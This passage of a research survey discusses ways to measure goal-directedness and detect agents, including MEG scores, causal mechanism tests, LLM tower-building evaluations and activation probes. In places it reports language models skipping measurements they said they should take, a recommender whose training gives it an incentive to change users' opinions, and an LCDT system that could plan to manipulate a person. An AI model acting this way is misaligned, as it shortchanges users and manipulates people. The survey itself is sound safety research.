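MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, restrict the goals differently. They consider only goals about chosen variables, such as the squares a system visits, and exclude goals about its own actions. They also measure goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a decision by assuming that it serves a certain goal than by guessing at random.

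To compute it, the tester first needs to know what pursuit of the goal would look like at every level of skill. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, she takes the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its level of success. From this set she picks the policy π′ that best predicts the actual policy π. The score is

MEG(π) = E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(decision | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

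where n is the number of options, the sum runs over all the decisions, and the average E_π is over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. For a single decision, π′ chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β measures skill, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting policy must also choose the cheese 80% of the time, so e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess between the two options. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).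 A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since consistently missing the cheese is unlikely to be an accident, and note that a minus sign would distinguish the two cases. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score either. With a simpler method that fixed β at 1, doubling all the utilities would raise the score of a mouse that always goes to the cheese, even though its behavior would be the same.

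MEG compares the goal with chance, whereas the Bayesian test compares it with a device. A thermostat that always heats a cold room would get the maximum MEG score for keeping the room warm, even though a one-line rule predicts its behavior just as well as that goal does. So a high score shows that the outcome isn't due to chance, but not that the goal explains the behavior better than a simple mechanism would. To label systems as agents or non-agents, a tester would also have to choose a threshold, and MacDermott and colleagues give no rule for choosing one.

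"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. The goal square gives +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment, the system made a fraction ε of its moves at random. Its MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5 and almost 0 at ε = 0.7. When a small neural network searched for the reward that best fitted the behavior, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.1 at the same values of ε.

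The large gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising because the system was mostly pursuing the true reward. It probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. MEG predicts behavior using policies that make mistakes much less often when they would lose a lot of reward, but a system that moves at random a tenth of the time does so beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. The Bayesian test assumes mistakes are random in this way and would fit the system better, though neither model of error is obviously right for people.

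In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave the system optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They attribute the overall fall to success at an easy task being weaker evidence of trying. The scores for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 because the system always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior fit a reward for those squares alone. With one square, the neural network's score was 34.3, whereas a perfect search would have scored at least as high as the true reward. The algorithm guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the search missed the right goal.

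### Objections to behavioral measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical objections is that if the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering is optimal and the mouse seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can't affect a goal always scores 0 for it, which covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it shows only that every behavior is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and a score of 0 is correct because wandering in a grid without cheese is no evidence of wanting cheese.

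Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here the mouse's moves do lead to the outcome, so it is less clear that the proof applies, but the score still follows from the definition of MEG. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is uniform guessing. MEG compares that policy with uniform guessing, so the score is 0. The score could rise above 0 if the tester also recorded how soon the mouse reached the black hole and the mouse always took the quickest route. They take this as a sign that the verdict depends on how one describes the situation, which is true, but every kind of test depends on the choice of variables in the same way.

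Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice, and its observed behavior may fit all of these goals equally well. The same problem appears in CliffWorld, where the system had an optimal policy for a goal of four squares, but the narrower goal of reaching the nearest ones scored almost twice as high. MEG gives narrow goals higher scores because fewer policies achieve them.

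MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. This helps a little, because a tester who suspects that a system has plans for next week can look for signs of them in its effects on tomorrow. For LCDT, it also doesn't matter which of several goals is the right one, as long as one of them reveals the decision. But the tester may measure none of them, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the model leaves out the variable that the system cares about.

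Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. They choose at the same time and can see each other's choices, so each decision depends on the other. The arrows then form a loop, which an ordinary causal graph does not allow. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could instead model each mouse's beliefs about the other, including its beliefs about the other's beliefs, but this quickly becomes unmanageable too.

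A partial reply is that computing MEG does not require a causal graph, only the ability to run different policies in the environment and see what happens. A tester can hold one mouse's policy constant, treat that mouse as part of the environment and measure the other. The score then applies only to that particular opponent, though. If a mouse moves away from the cheese as a bluff, and the simulated opponent never falls for bluffs, the move looks like a mistake. This objection is the most serious of the four for LCDT, because a system needs the rule precisely when other agents are around and may be responding to each other.

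Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. In their view, a score describes how well a particular model fits the system, not a property of the system by itself. Dennett could accept this and still claim that some models fit much better than others.

### Separating ability from willingness

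All these calculations can make an incompetent system look as if it has no goal. If winning is the only goal tested for, a person who is very bad at chess but wants very much to win may look almost random. The Bayesian test allows for errors and MEG allows for low skill, but both still give less evidence of a goal when the system performs badly.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by asking how much of its ability a system uses. Their measure is

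GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A value of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, even if that is not very well. Suppose random building produces towers 15 cm high on average, a model's measured abilities should allow 18 cm, and the model actually builds towers 17 cm high. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

To estimate a model's full ability at a task, researchers divide the task into parts and test each part separately. In one example, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two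 blocks that seem tallest. If the model builds lower towers than this simulated builder, it has not used all its ability.

They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully.

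The method assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones, and that the model understands how the parts fit together. It also measures only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, so a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal instead of pursuing the stated one halfheartedly. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system is not an agent. The useful lesson for labeling is to judge a suspected agent's behavior against its abilities, which requires separate tests that a passive observer can't run.

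*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran into the same difficulty. It tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could move through a grid to a goal square. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more obstacles, which probably reflects limited ability rather than weaker pursuit of the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

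Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some grids that had no door to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A behavioral test that included "collect keys" as a possible goal would find some evidence that the model had that goal. But the model may only have associated keys with puzzles of this type, and its movements do not show which explanation is right. They conclude that behavioral evaluation needs to be combined with an examination of the model's internals.

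The explanations matter because they lead to different predictions for new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such predictions are limited even if the observer already knows that a world model guides the system's behavior. Several combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same observed behavior but different behavior in a new environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in MEG, which measures only how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations the system meets. They suggest that deliberately changing those situations could distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

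## Testing by changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions led to different outcomes. For example, a firm will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. The definition also works when behavior is too simple to test by compression. "The mouse goes right" is already about as short as possible, so adding a goal can't shorten the description. But we can still test whether the mouse starts going left after someone moves the cheese.

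Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right yields the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left yields it with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). The difference is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With the original values, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

| p (ice) | q (cheese) | Success going right | Success going left | Informed mouse goes |
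|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either way |

When p is 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose, so an informed mouse should aim away from the cheese. A clockwork toy that always rolls right matches the informed mouse in the first and fourth rows but not in the second and third. An experimenter who changed the ice and the cheese together could therefore miss the difference between them.

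### Mechanisms, and what the mouse values for itself

To represent these changes, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable to the graph for each ordinary variable. M_X is the mechanism for the mouse's position, which is p. M_U is the mechanism for its utility, which is q, and M_D is the mechanism for its decision, which is its policy. Work on causality usually assumes that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. That holds for the ice and the cheese, but a mouse that learns adapts its policy to both, so the graph has arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D. These arrows run in the opposite direction to D → X → U because the policy depends on what the action leads to.

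An ordinary intervention, such as picking the mouse up and putting it down on the right, happens in one episode, after the mouse has settled on its policy. A mechanism intervention lasts through all the episodes, so the mouse can learn about it and adapt. Strictly speaking, the experimenter would need infinitely many episodes to measure the resulting policy.

Kenton and colleagues use a slot-machine example to show that arrows between mechanisms summarize ordinary learning. The same derivation works for two rounds of the mouse's game. The cheese distribution in round one affects whether the mouse finds cheese, which affects its policy in round two. If the modeler leaves the events of round one out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the first cheese distribution to the second policy. The modeler then merges each mechanism with its copy in the other round, which gives M_U → M_D.

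Both the ice and the cheese affect the policy, but the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two cases by cutting connections. The experimenter cuts a variable off from its causes with a lasting change that makes it ignore them, so that the mouse can learn about this too. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

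1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once she has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

The arrow M_U → M_D meets the first condition because U affects nothing further in the graph. To check the second, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random side in every episode, whichever way it tried to go. The mouse's choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its policy stops responding to where the cheese tends to be, and the arrow is terminal.

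The arrow M_X → M_D fails the first condition. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was useful only as a way to get cheese. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its warmth would keep adapting to the ice, and the test would count its position as something it values for its own sake.

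### From experiments to labels, and back

The first of the paper's three algorithms finds the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies the first, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes for any setting of the others, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, varying D with X held fixed does not affect the cheese, so there is no arrow from D to U. Varying M_U with the ice held fixed changes the policy, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. She then applies the two cutting conditions to each arrow between mechanisms. Even six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and each pair may need many settings of the other four.

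The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language summary of the work, explains that an incoming terminal arrow indicates a decision and an outgoing one indicates a utility. The only terminal arrow in the mouse example is M_U → M_D, so D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is an ordinary chance variable. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point.

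The third algorithm takes a finished diagram with labeled decisions and utilities and derives the arrows between mechanisms. For each decision and each other variable, it checks whether changing the variable's mechanism could alter the best policy for the decision. It does this using only the diagram, by adding an imaginary extra cause to the variable. If this cause could still provide information about the agent's utility once the decision and everything the agent observed are known, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable's mechanism to the decision's mechanism. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and the diagram has a path to it from the decision that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

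Given D → X → U, the third algorithm returns the arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D and marks only the second as terminal. A modeler can use this algorithm to turn a hand-drawn diagram into testable predictions about which changes should make the agent adapt. Kenton and colleagues prove that applying the second algorithm to the result gives back the original diagram. Converting a graph with mechanisms into an ordinary decision diagram can lose information, because the graph may contain arrows that the diagram cannot show.

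### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 says that the first two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, including the arrows, the labels and the grouping into agents. It requires five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities are connected by paths from the former to the latter, and no such path connects different agents.
2. After any change of mechanisms, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation, given what the others do.
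3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way she likes.

The mouse example illustrates the proof. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter stop the mouse from slipping and always put the cheese on the right, and by assumption 2 the mouse then goes right. When she always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left, so the algorithm must draw M_U → M_D. When she stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, every policy becomes equally good. By assumption 3, the policy then stays the same wherever she puts the cheese, so the arrow is terminal and D gets its label.

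The proof must also show that nothing else is labeled a decision, and for this it relies on assumption 4, which nearly states the conclusion. So the theorem doesn't establish that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that without the full set of assumptions, the method still finds a decision if some available change would alter the best policy, the agent can learn of that change, and the model includes an outcome that matters enough to the agent. But the method may also label things that aren't decisions.

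A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post announcing the paper asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but had only half-developed ideas about how. Until someone defines them, the test's result depends heavily on how long the experiment lasts. Changing the world for an afternoon would reveal decisions only in systems that learn quickly, whereas changing it for a million years could also reveal them in reflexes.

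### Two diagrams that hid an influence

The method is meant to catch mistakes in hand-drawn diagrams. In the actor-critic system, the critic's ratings (Q) guide the actor's choice of action (A). The action leads to a state (S) and a reward (R). The actor's utility (Y) is the critic's rating of the action it chose. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the rating matches the reward.

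Kenton and colleagues reject a plausible diagram in which the critic is the only agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised it with them as a reason to doubt conclusions about incentives drawn from such diagrams. In this diagram, the critic's ratings affect its utility only through Y, while the state and reward lie on a separate path that starts at the action. A standard analysis covers only variables on a path from a decision to its utility, so it misses the system's influence on the state and reward, even though engineers train such systems to reach states that bring reward.

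If an experimenter swaps the states that two actions lead to and then continues training, the critic rates the actions differently. The actor doesn't respond to the swap if she holds the ratings fixed, but it does respond when she changes the ratings. The algorithms therefore label both the action A and the ratings Q as decisions and assign them to different agents. The actor and critic influence the state together, because the critic learns which action earns more reward and the actor follows the critic's ratings. The standard analysis covers only single agents, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a multi-agent version needs to be developed.

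They also accepted a simpler diagram, with a single agent that pursues reward, but gave no argument for it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies one. In the simpler model, the combined system picks the action with the best reward. The paper proves that this model gives the same results as the detailed one under matching interventions, and that every change to a mechanism in the simpler model corresponds to a change someone could make in the detailed one. It also proves that grouping variables can't create an agent out of parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything, provided that the grouping loses no information about what the new variable depends on.

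The other diagram concerns systems that recommend content. Critics worry that these systems push users toward extreme views, which make clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. The diagram contains the user's original opinion, a model of that opinion, the recommended content, the user's opinion afterward, and the predicted clicks. No path from the content to the predicted clicks passes through the later opinion, so the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinion.

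Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose engineers derive them from past clicks, and users become easier to inflame. An angry article now shifts their opinions further, and they click more afterward. The new data changes the rule for predicting clicks, and the recommender trained on that rule shows different articles. Its policy has adapted to the way content changes people's opinions, which by this test indicates that it influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. If the engineers derive the predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how opinions shift, the policy doesn't adapt in this way and the original conclusion stands.

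The same diagram fits both versions of the system, so the diagram alone can't show whether the design is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is reliable only if the mechanisms of all non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. In the unsafe version, the mechanism for predicting clicks has an incoming arrow.

### Two cases the method gets wrong

The first assumption doesn't hold in either of the cases where Kenton and colleagues report a failure. In an assistance game, a person and a robot make decisions in turn and share a utility. The person knows her own preferences, while the robot has to infer them from her actions. The first algorithm finds the right arrows, but the second connects all the decisions through the shared utility and reports a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might distinguish the two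 agents. This error is harmless for LCDT, since the rule doesn't depend on which agent a decision belongs to.

The second failure is more serious. In the paper's abstract example, the first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both utilities. For instance, Ann decides each morning whether to leave a ladder in the garden. The ladder is no use to her, but it helps her neighbor Bob prune his tree, and she gets more light when he does. Bob can't see the ladder from his house, but he knows her habits. If she usually leaves it out, he regularly comes over to prune.

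Ann gains from her policy but not from leaving the ladder out on any particular morning. The algorithm tests her decision with Bob's policy held fixed. The ladder then makes no difference to her light, so it gives her no reason to adapt, and the algorithm labels both her decision and her light as chance variables. People who keep promises or build a reputation are often in Ann's position. An LCDT system with this labeling would treat her choice about the ladder as a chance event, and could plan to manipulate it.

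Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents that choose a policy for its effect on other agents' policies. Jørgensen and colleagues let the modeler replace the best-response assumption with another rule of rationality, which might fix this. Under their "first mover" rule, an agent expects the others to adapt to its choice and chooses accordingly, which describes Ann well. But to follow this rule, an agent needs its own list of which other variables are agents and what they want. A tester using the rule would therefore have to specify whom Ann regards as an agent before finding out whether Ann is an agent.

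### Learning and imperfect play

In the model, every agent switches to its new policy as soon as someone changes a mechanism. A real mouse takes time to learn, and the experimenter has to guess how long. If she stops after ten episodes, a mouse that needs fifty will look like a mechanical system that doesn't adapt. This seems fairly easy to fix by recording how often the mouse goes right in successive blocks of episodes and continuing until the proportion settles. The test still can't distinguish a system that never adapts from one that would have adapted if she had continued longer.

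The method does not handle agents that learn fast enough to change their policy within an episode. A commenter on the forum post noted that people can drop a policy after a single event, and that others who know this will plan around it. In the causal graph, this influence would be an arrow from an ordinary variable (the event) to a mechanism (the policy). The first algorithm does not allow such arrows and returns an error if it finds one.

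*Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) represents such switches by treating each pattern of influences as a state and describing what moves the system from one state to another. In a game of tag, each player's position affects the other's, but the kind of influence changes from "chasing" to "escaping" when one tags the other. An observer can infer the state from whether a player is moving toward the other or away. The paper also traces an influence back to a policy. If one agent follows another, an ordinary causal graph shows the leader's position as the cause of the follower's, but the influence disappears if the follower adopts a policy of standing still.

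Recovering such mechanisms from unlabeled data is harder. In one experiment on pairs of variables, Willig and colleagues identified the right number of mechanisms in 81% of cases when there was one, 54% when there were two and 22% when there were three. Their approach could help describe fast switches, but it would not show on its own that a player switched because of what its actions now lead to.

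Current AI agents can also change their approach mid-task, and researchers have begun to test this. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies whether agents working in a computer terminal revise their strategy when their assumptions about the environment prove false partway through, which is close to moving the cheese while the mouse is on its way. The paper is about reliability rather than whether the systems are agents, but it builds controlled variations of an environment, which an adaptation test needs. It also proposes similar environments for testing whether an agent abandons an unpromising strategy as evidence against it accumulates.

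Some recent theory leaves out the learning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, which gives a policy for every way the environment might change. The mouse's map would assign "right" to q = 0.9 and "left" to q = 0.1. A map that assigns "right" to everything also satisfies this definition, so the clockwork toy would count as an agent. The paper separately defines a "robustly capable" agent, whose policy is optimal after every change. This excludes the toy, but also any mouse that makes mistakes. These definitions are much less useful for finding agents than for proving theorems about systems already assumed to be agents.

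Detection does not seem to require the assumption of perfect play. Suppose a mouse goes to the better side only 80% of the time. It goes right in about 40 of 50 episodes when the cheese is mostly on the right, and in about 10 of 50 when the cheese is mostly on the left. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. Mistakes can also cause false alarms, because a bored mouse may change its habits for no reason, which violates assumption 3. The experimenter can check for this by running a second block of episodes without moving the cheese and measuring how much the mouse's habits change.

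Perfect play matters more when there are several agents, as in the grid with two mice, where each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. Rajcic and Søgaard note that an analyst must decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and usually has to assume that they share a good deal of knowledge about the game. An experimenter can avoid some of these assumptions by watching what the mice do instead of calculating what they should do. But she must hold one mouse's policy fixed while she tests the other, which is easy with two programs in a simulation but hard with real mice.

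### Degrees of agency

The algorithms label a variable a decision if its mechanism responds in the required way, however slightly. A mouse that goes right 51% of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right, and 49% of the time when it is mostly on the left, gets the same label as one that switches completely. Detecting such a small difference takes many episodes, so the first mouse's label also depends on how many the experimenter runs.

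MacDermott and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Kenton's, present their goal-directedness score (MEG) partly as a remedy for this, but they leave computing it across interventions to future work. In the mouse example, a tester could compute one score for both cheese distributions together, using the same goal and the same level of skill throughout. A mouse that always goes to the better side would score ln 2, or 0.69, per decision, and one that does so 80% of the time would score 0.19. The clockwork toy would score 0.69 on the first distribution alone but 0 over both, because any skill level that predicts its move better in one case predicts it worse in the other by at least as much. The combined score would therefore exclude the toy, as the adaptation test does, and would also measure how goal-directed a system is.

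Jørgensen and colleagues grade agency by how well treating a system as an agent predicts the results of interventions. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes determined how much each country polluted. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline of no change.

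| How the country decides | Error, country as one agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of the votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Randomly chosen citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

By this measure, a country that follows its median voter acts much like an agent, but treating a country that obeys a random citizen as an agent is worse than not doing so. These results come from simulations with simple preferences, intended as a proof of concept. Since a constant utility function fits any behavior, a variable counts as a non-trivial agent only if it also behaves differently in at least two situations.

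Systems can also be graded by where their policies come from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and planners, to systems that devise open-ended policies as they run. An automated trading system that carries out strategies written by analysts is near the low end. This scale can disagree with the adaptation test. A classical planner searches a model that engineers wrote beforehand, so if the cheese moves and nobody updates the model, the planner keeps going right. A much simpler program that adjusts a single number after each episode learns to go left.

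### Can anyone run the experiments?

Finding causal arrows is difficult even when no agents are involved. With noisy data, a weak influence looks like no influence, and the number of possible arrows grows quickly with the number of variables. In the discussion of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, one of them agreed that causal inference is hard and that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He or she saw the work's value as mainly conceptual, because an experiment that could be run in principle gives the word "agent" a definite meaning. This is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone who needs actual labels, as the designers of an LCDT system would.

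Progress since then has been limited. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns a hidden causal graph by intervening repeatedly and testing whether the resulting changes are statistically significant. The algorithm did better than methods that only observe, except when it could make very few interventions, and it often recovered the graph without errors. Two obstacles remain to using such an algorithm to find agents. The graphs in these experiments contain no loops, but two agents' policies can influence each other, which creates a loop. Changing a mechanism also takes longer than changing a variable, because the experimenter has to wait for every learner to adapt before measuring anything.

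Language models have not removed the need for assumptions either. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes a system in which they help people inspect data, clarify assumptions and choose a method, while established algorithms search for the causal graph. Every causal claim is tied to assumptions stated in advance. The reliability problem therefore looks easiest to fix in software simulations, where experiments are cheap and the experimenter controls everything, and hardest to fix for people, whose surroundings the experimenter can rarely change for long enough.

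Dividing variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms is a deeper problem, because better experiments won't solve it. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on before it moves. The location of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, and both affect whether it gets the cheese. If a modeler treats the location and the mouse's response as mechanisms, the graph has the same form as the one Kenton and colleagues use, and their method finds an agent. If she treats them as ordinary variables, the method finds none, although both graphs describe the same mouse. A commenter on the forum post made a similar complaint about the recommender, arguing that the model of the user's opinion is really a mechanism, though the diagram treats it as an ordinary variable.

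Kenton and colleagues use a repeated game to distinguish ordinary variables from mechanisms. Ordinary variables describe what happens within one round, while mechanisms govern how the rounds turn out. This works well for a mouse put back in the same grid every morning. The distinction is much less clear for a government, or for an AI system in the middle of a long conversation, because the tester first has to decide when one round ends and the next begins.

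## Looking for goals and planning inside a network

An internal test doesn't require the tester to change the system's surroundings or wait for it to learn. She can apply the test to a network with a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change after training. But she needs access to the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

A researcher might look for a represented goal, meaning activations that stand for an outcome and guide the choice of action. She might also look for search, in which the network computes where possible actions lead and selects among them, or for a mechanism that updates the policy based on what happened before. A network can have one of these without the others. For example, a chess program with a fixed search routine searches but never changes its policy.

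### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe scores each possible answer k as w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe predicts the fact well on new cases, the activations contain information about it.

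The network may not use that information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the behavior. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

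Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used both methods on language models completing rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". They asked whether a model has already chosen a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, linear probes at the line break predicted the second line's final word much better than probes at later positions.

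Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time at the most sensitive layer. The other two models almost never did, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line made them switch. So these two models seem to rely on that word as they write and make little use of the information at the line break. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break.

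### Sparse rewards as a substitute for goals

To train a probe for goal-directedness in general, researchers need examples of networks that are known to have goals and networks that are known to lack them. Nobody has such a collection. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used the type of training as a substitute. They compared systems trained on sparse rewards, which only a few states or events provide, with systems trained on dense rewards, which almost everything provides. They reasoned that a policy suited to sparse rewards has to look further ahead. Their measure is

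G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense) = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability a classifier gives to "sparse" after training on equal numbers of each type. If p is 0.8, G is 4.

For language models, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math word problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another from a single random token. They trained a classifier on the activations of both, then applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It correctly ranked these models by how many tokens they had learned from, with the ten-token models in the middle. Its accuracy for models that had learned from every token was above 70%.

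This suggests that the type of training leaves a trace in the activations, but not that the trace is goal-directedness. A model that learns from one random token per text gets less feedback, and it is hard to see why that would give it more of a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth, and that the classifier may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process. In a related experiment with a simulated taxi game, the classifiers examined policies instead of activations. Worryingly, the goal-directedness ratings hardly changed when the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

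### Objections to looking for goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard, who also object to behavioral measures, argue that the same goal can take very different forms in different networks, or even within one network. A probe that detects one form may miss the others. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed toward cheese without representing cheese. They cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task instead of a particular goal.

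Rajcic and Søgaard support the first objection with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. Other classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifiers' own limitations may explain this. Raw weights are also much harder to interpret than activations, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network does. And a network that separates points has no actions to plan. The experiment is a good reason not to read goals directly from weights, but it provides little evidence about probing activations while a network pursues a goal.

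The objection about different forms applies mainly to a universal goal detector. Researchers studying a single network can train new probes for it, and they can look for planning without first finding a complete representation of the goal.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

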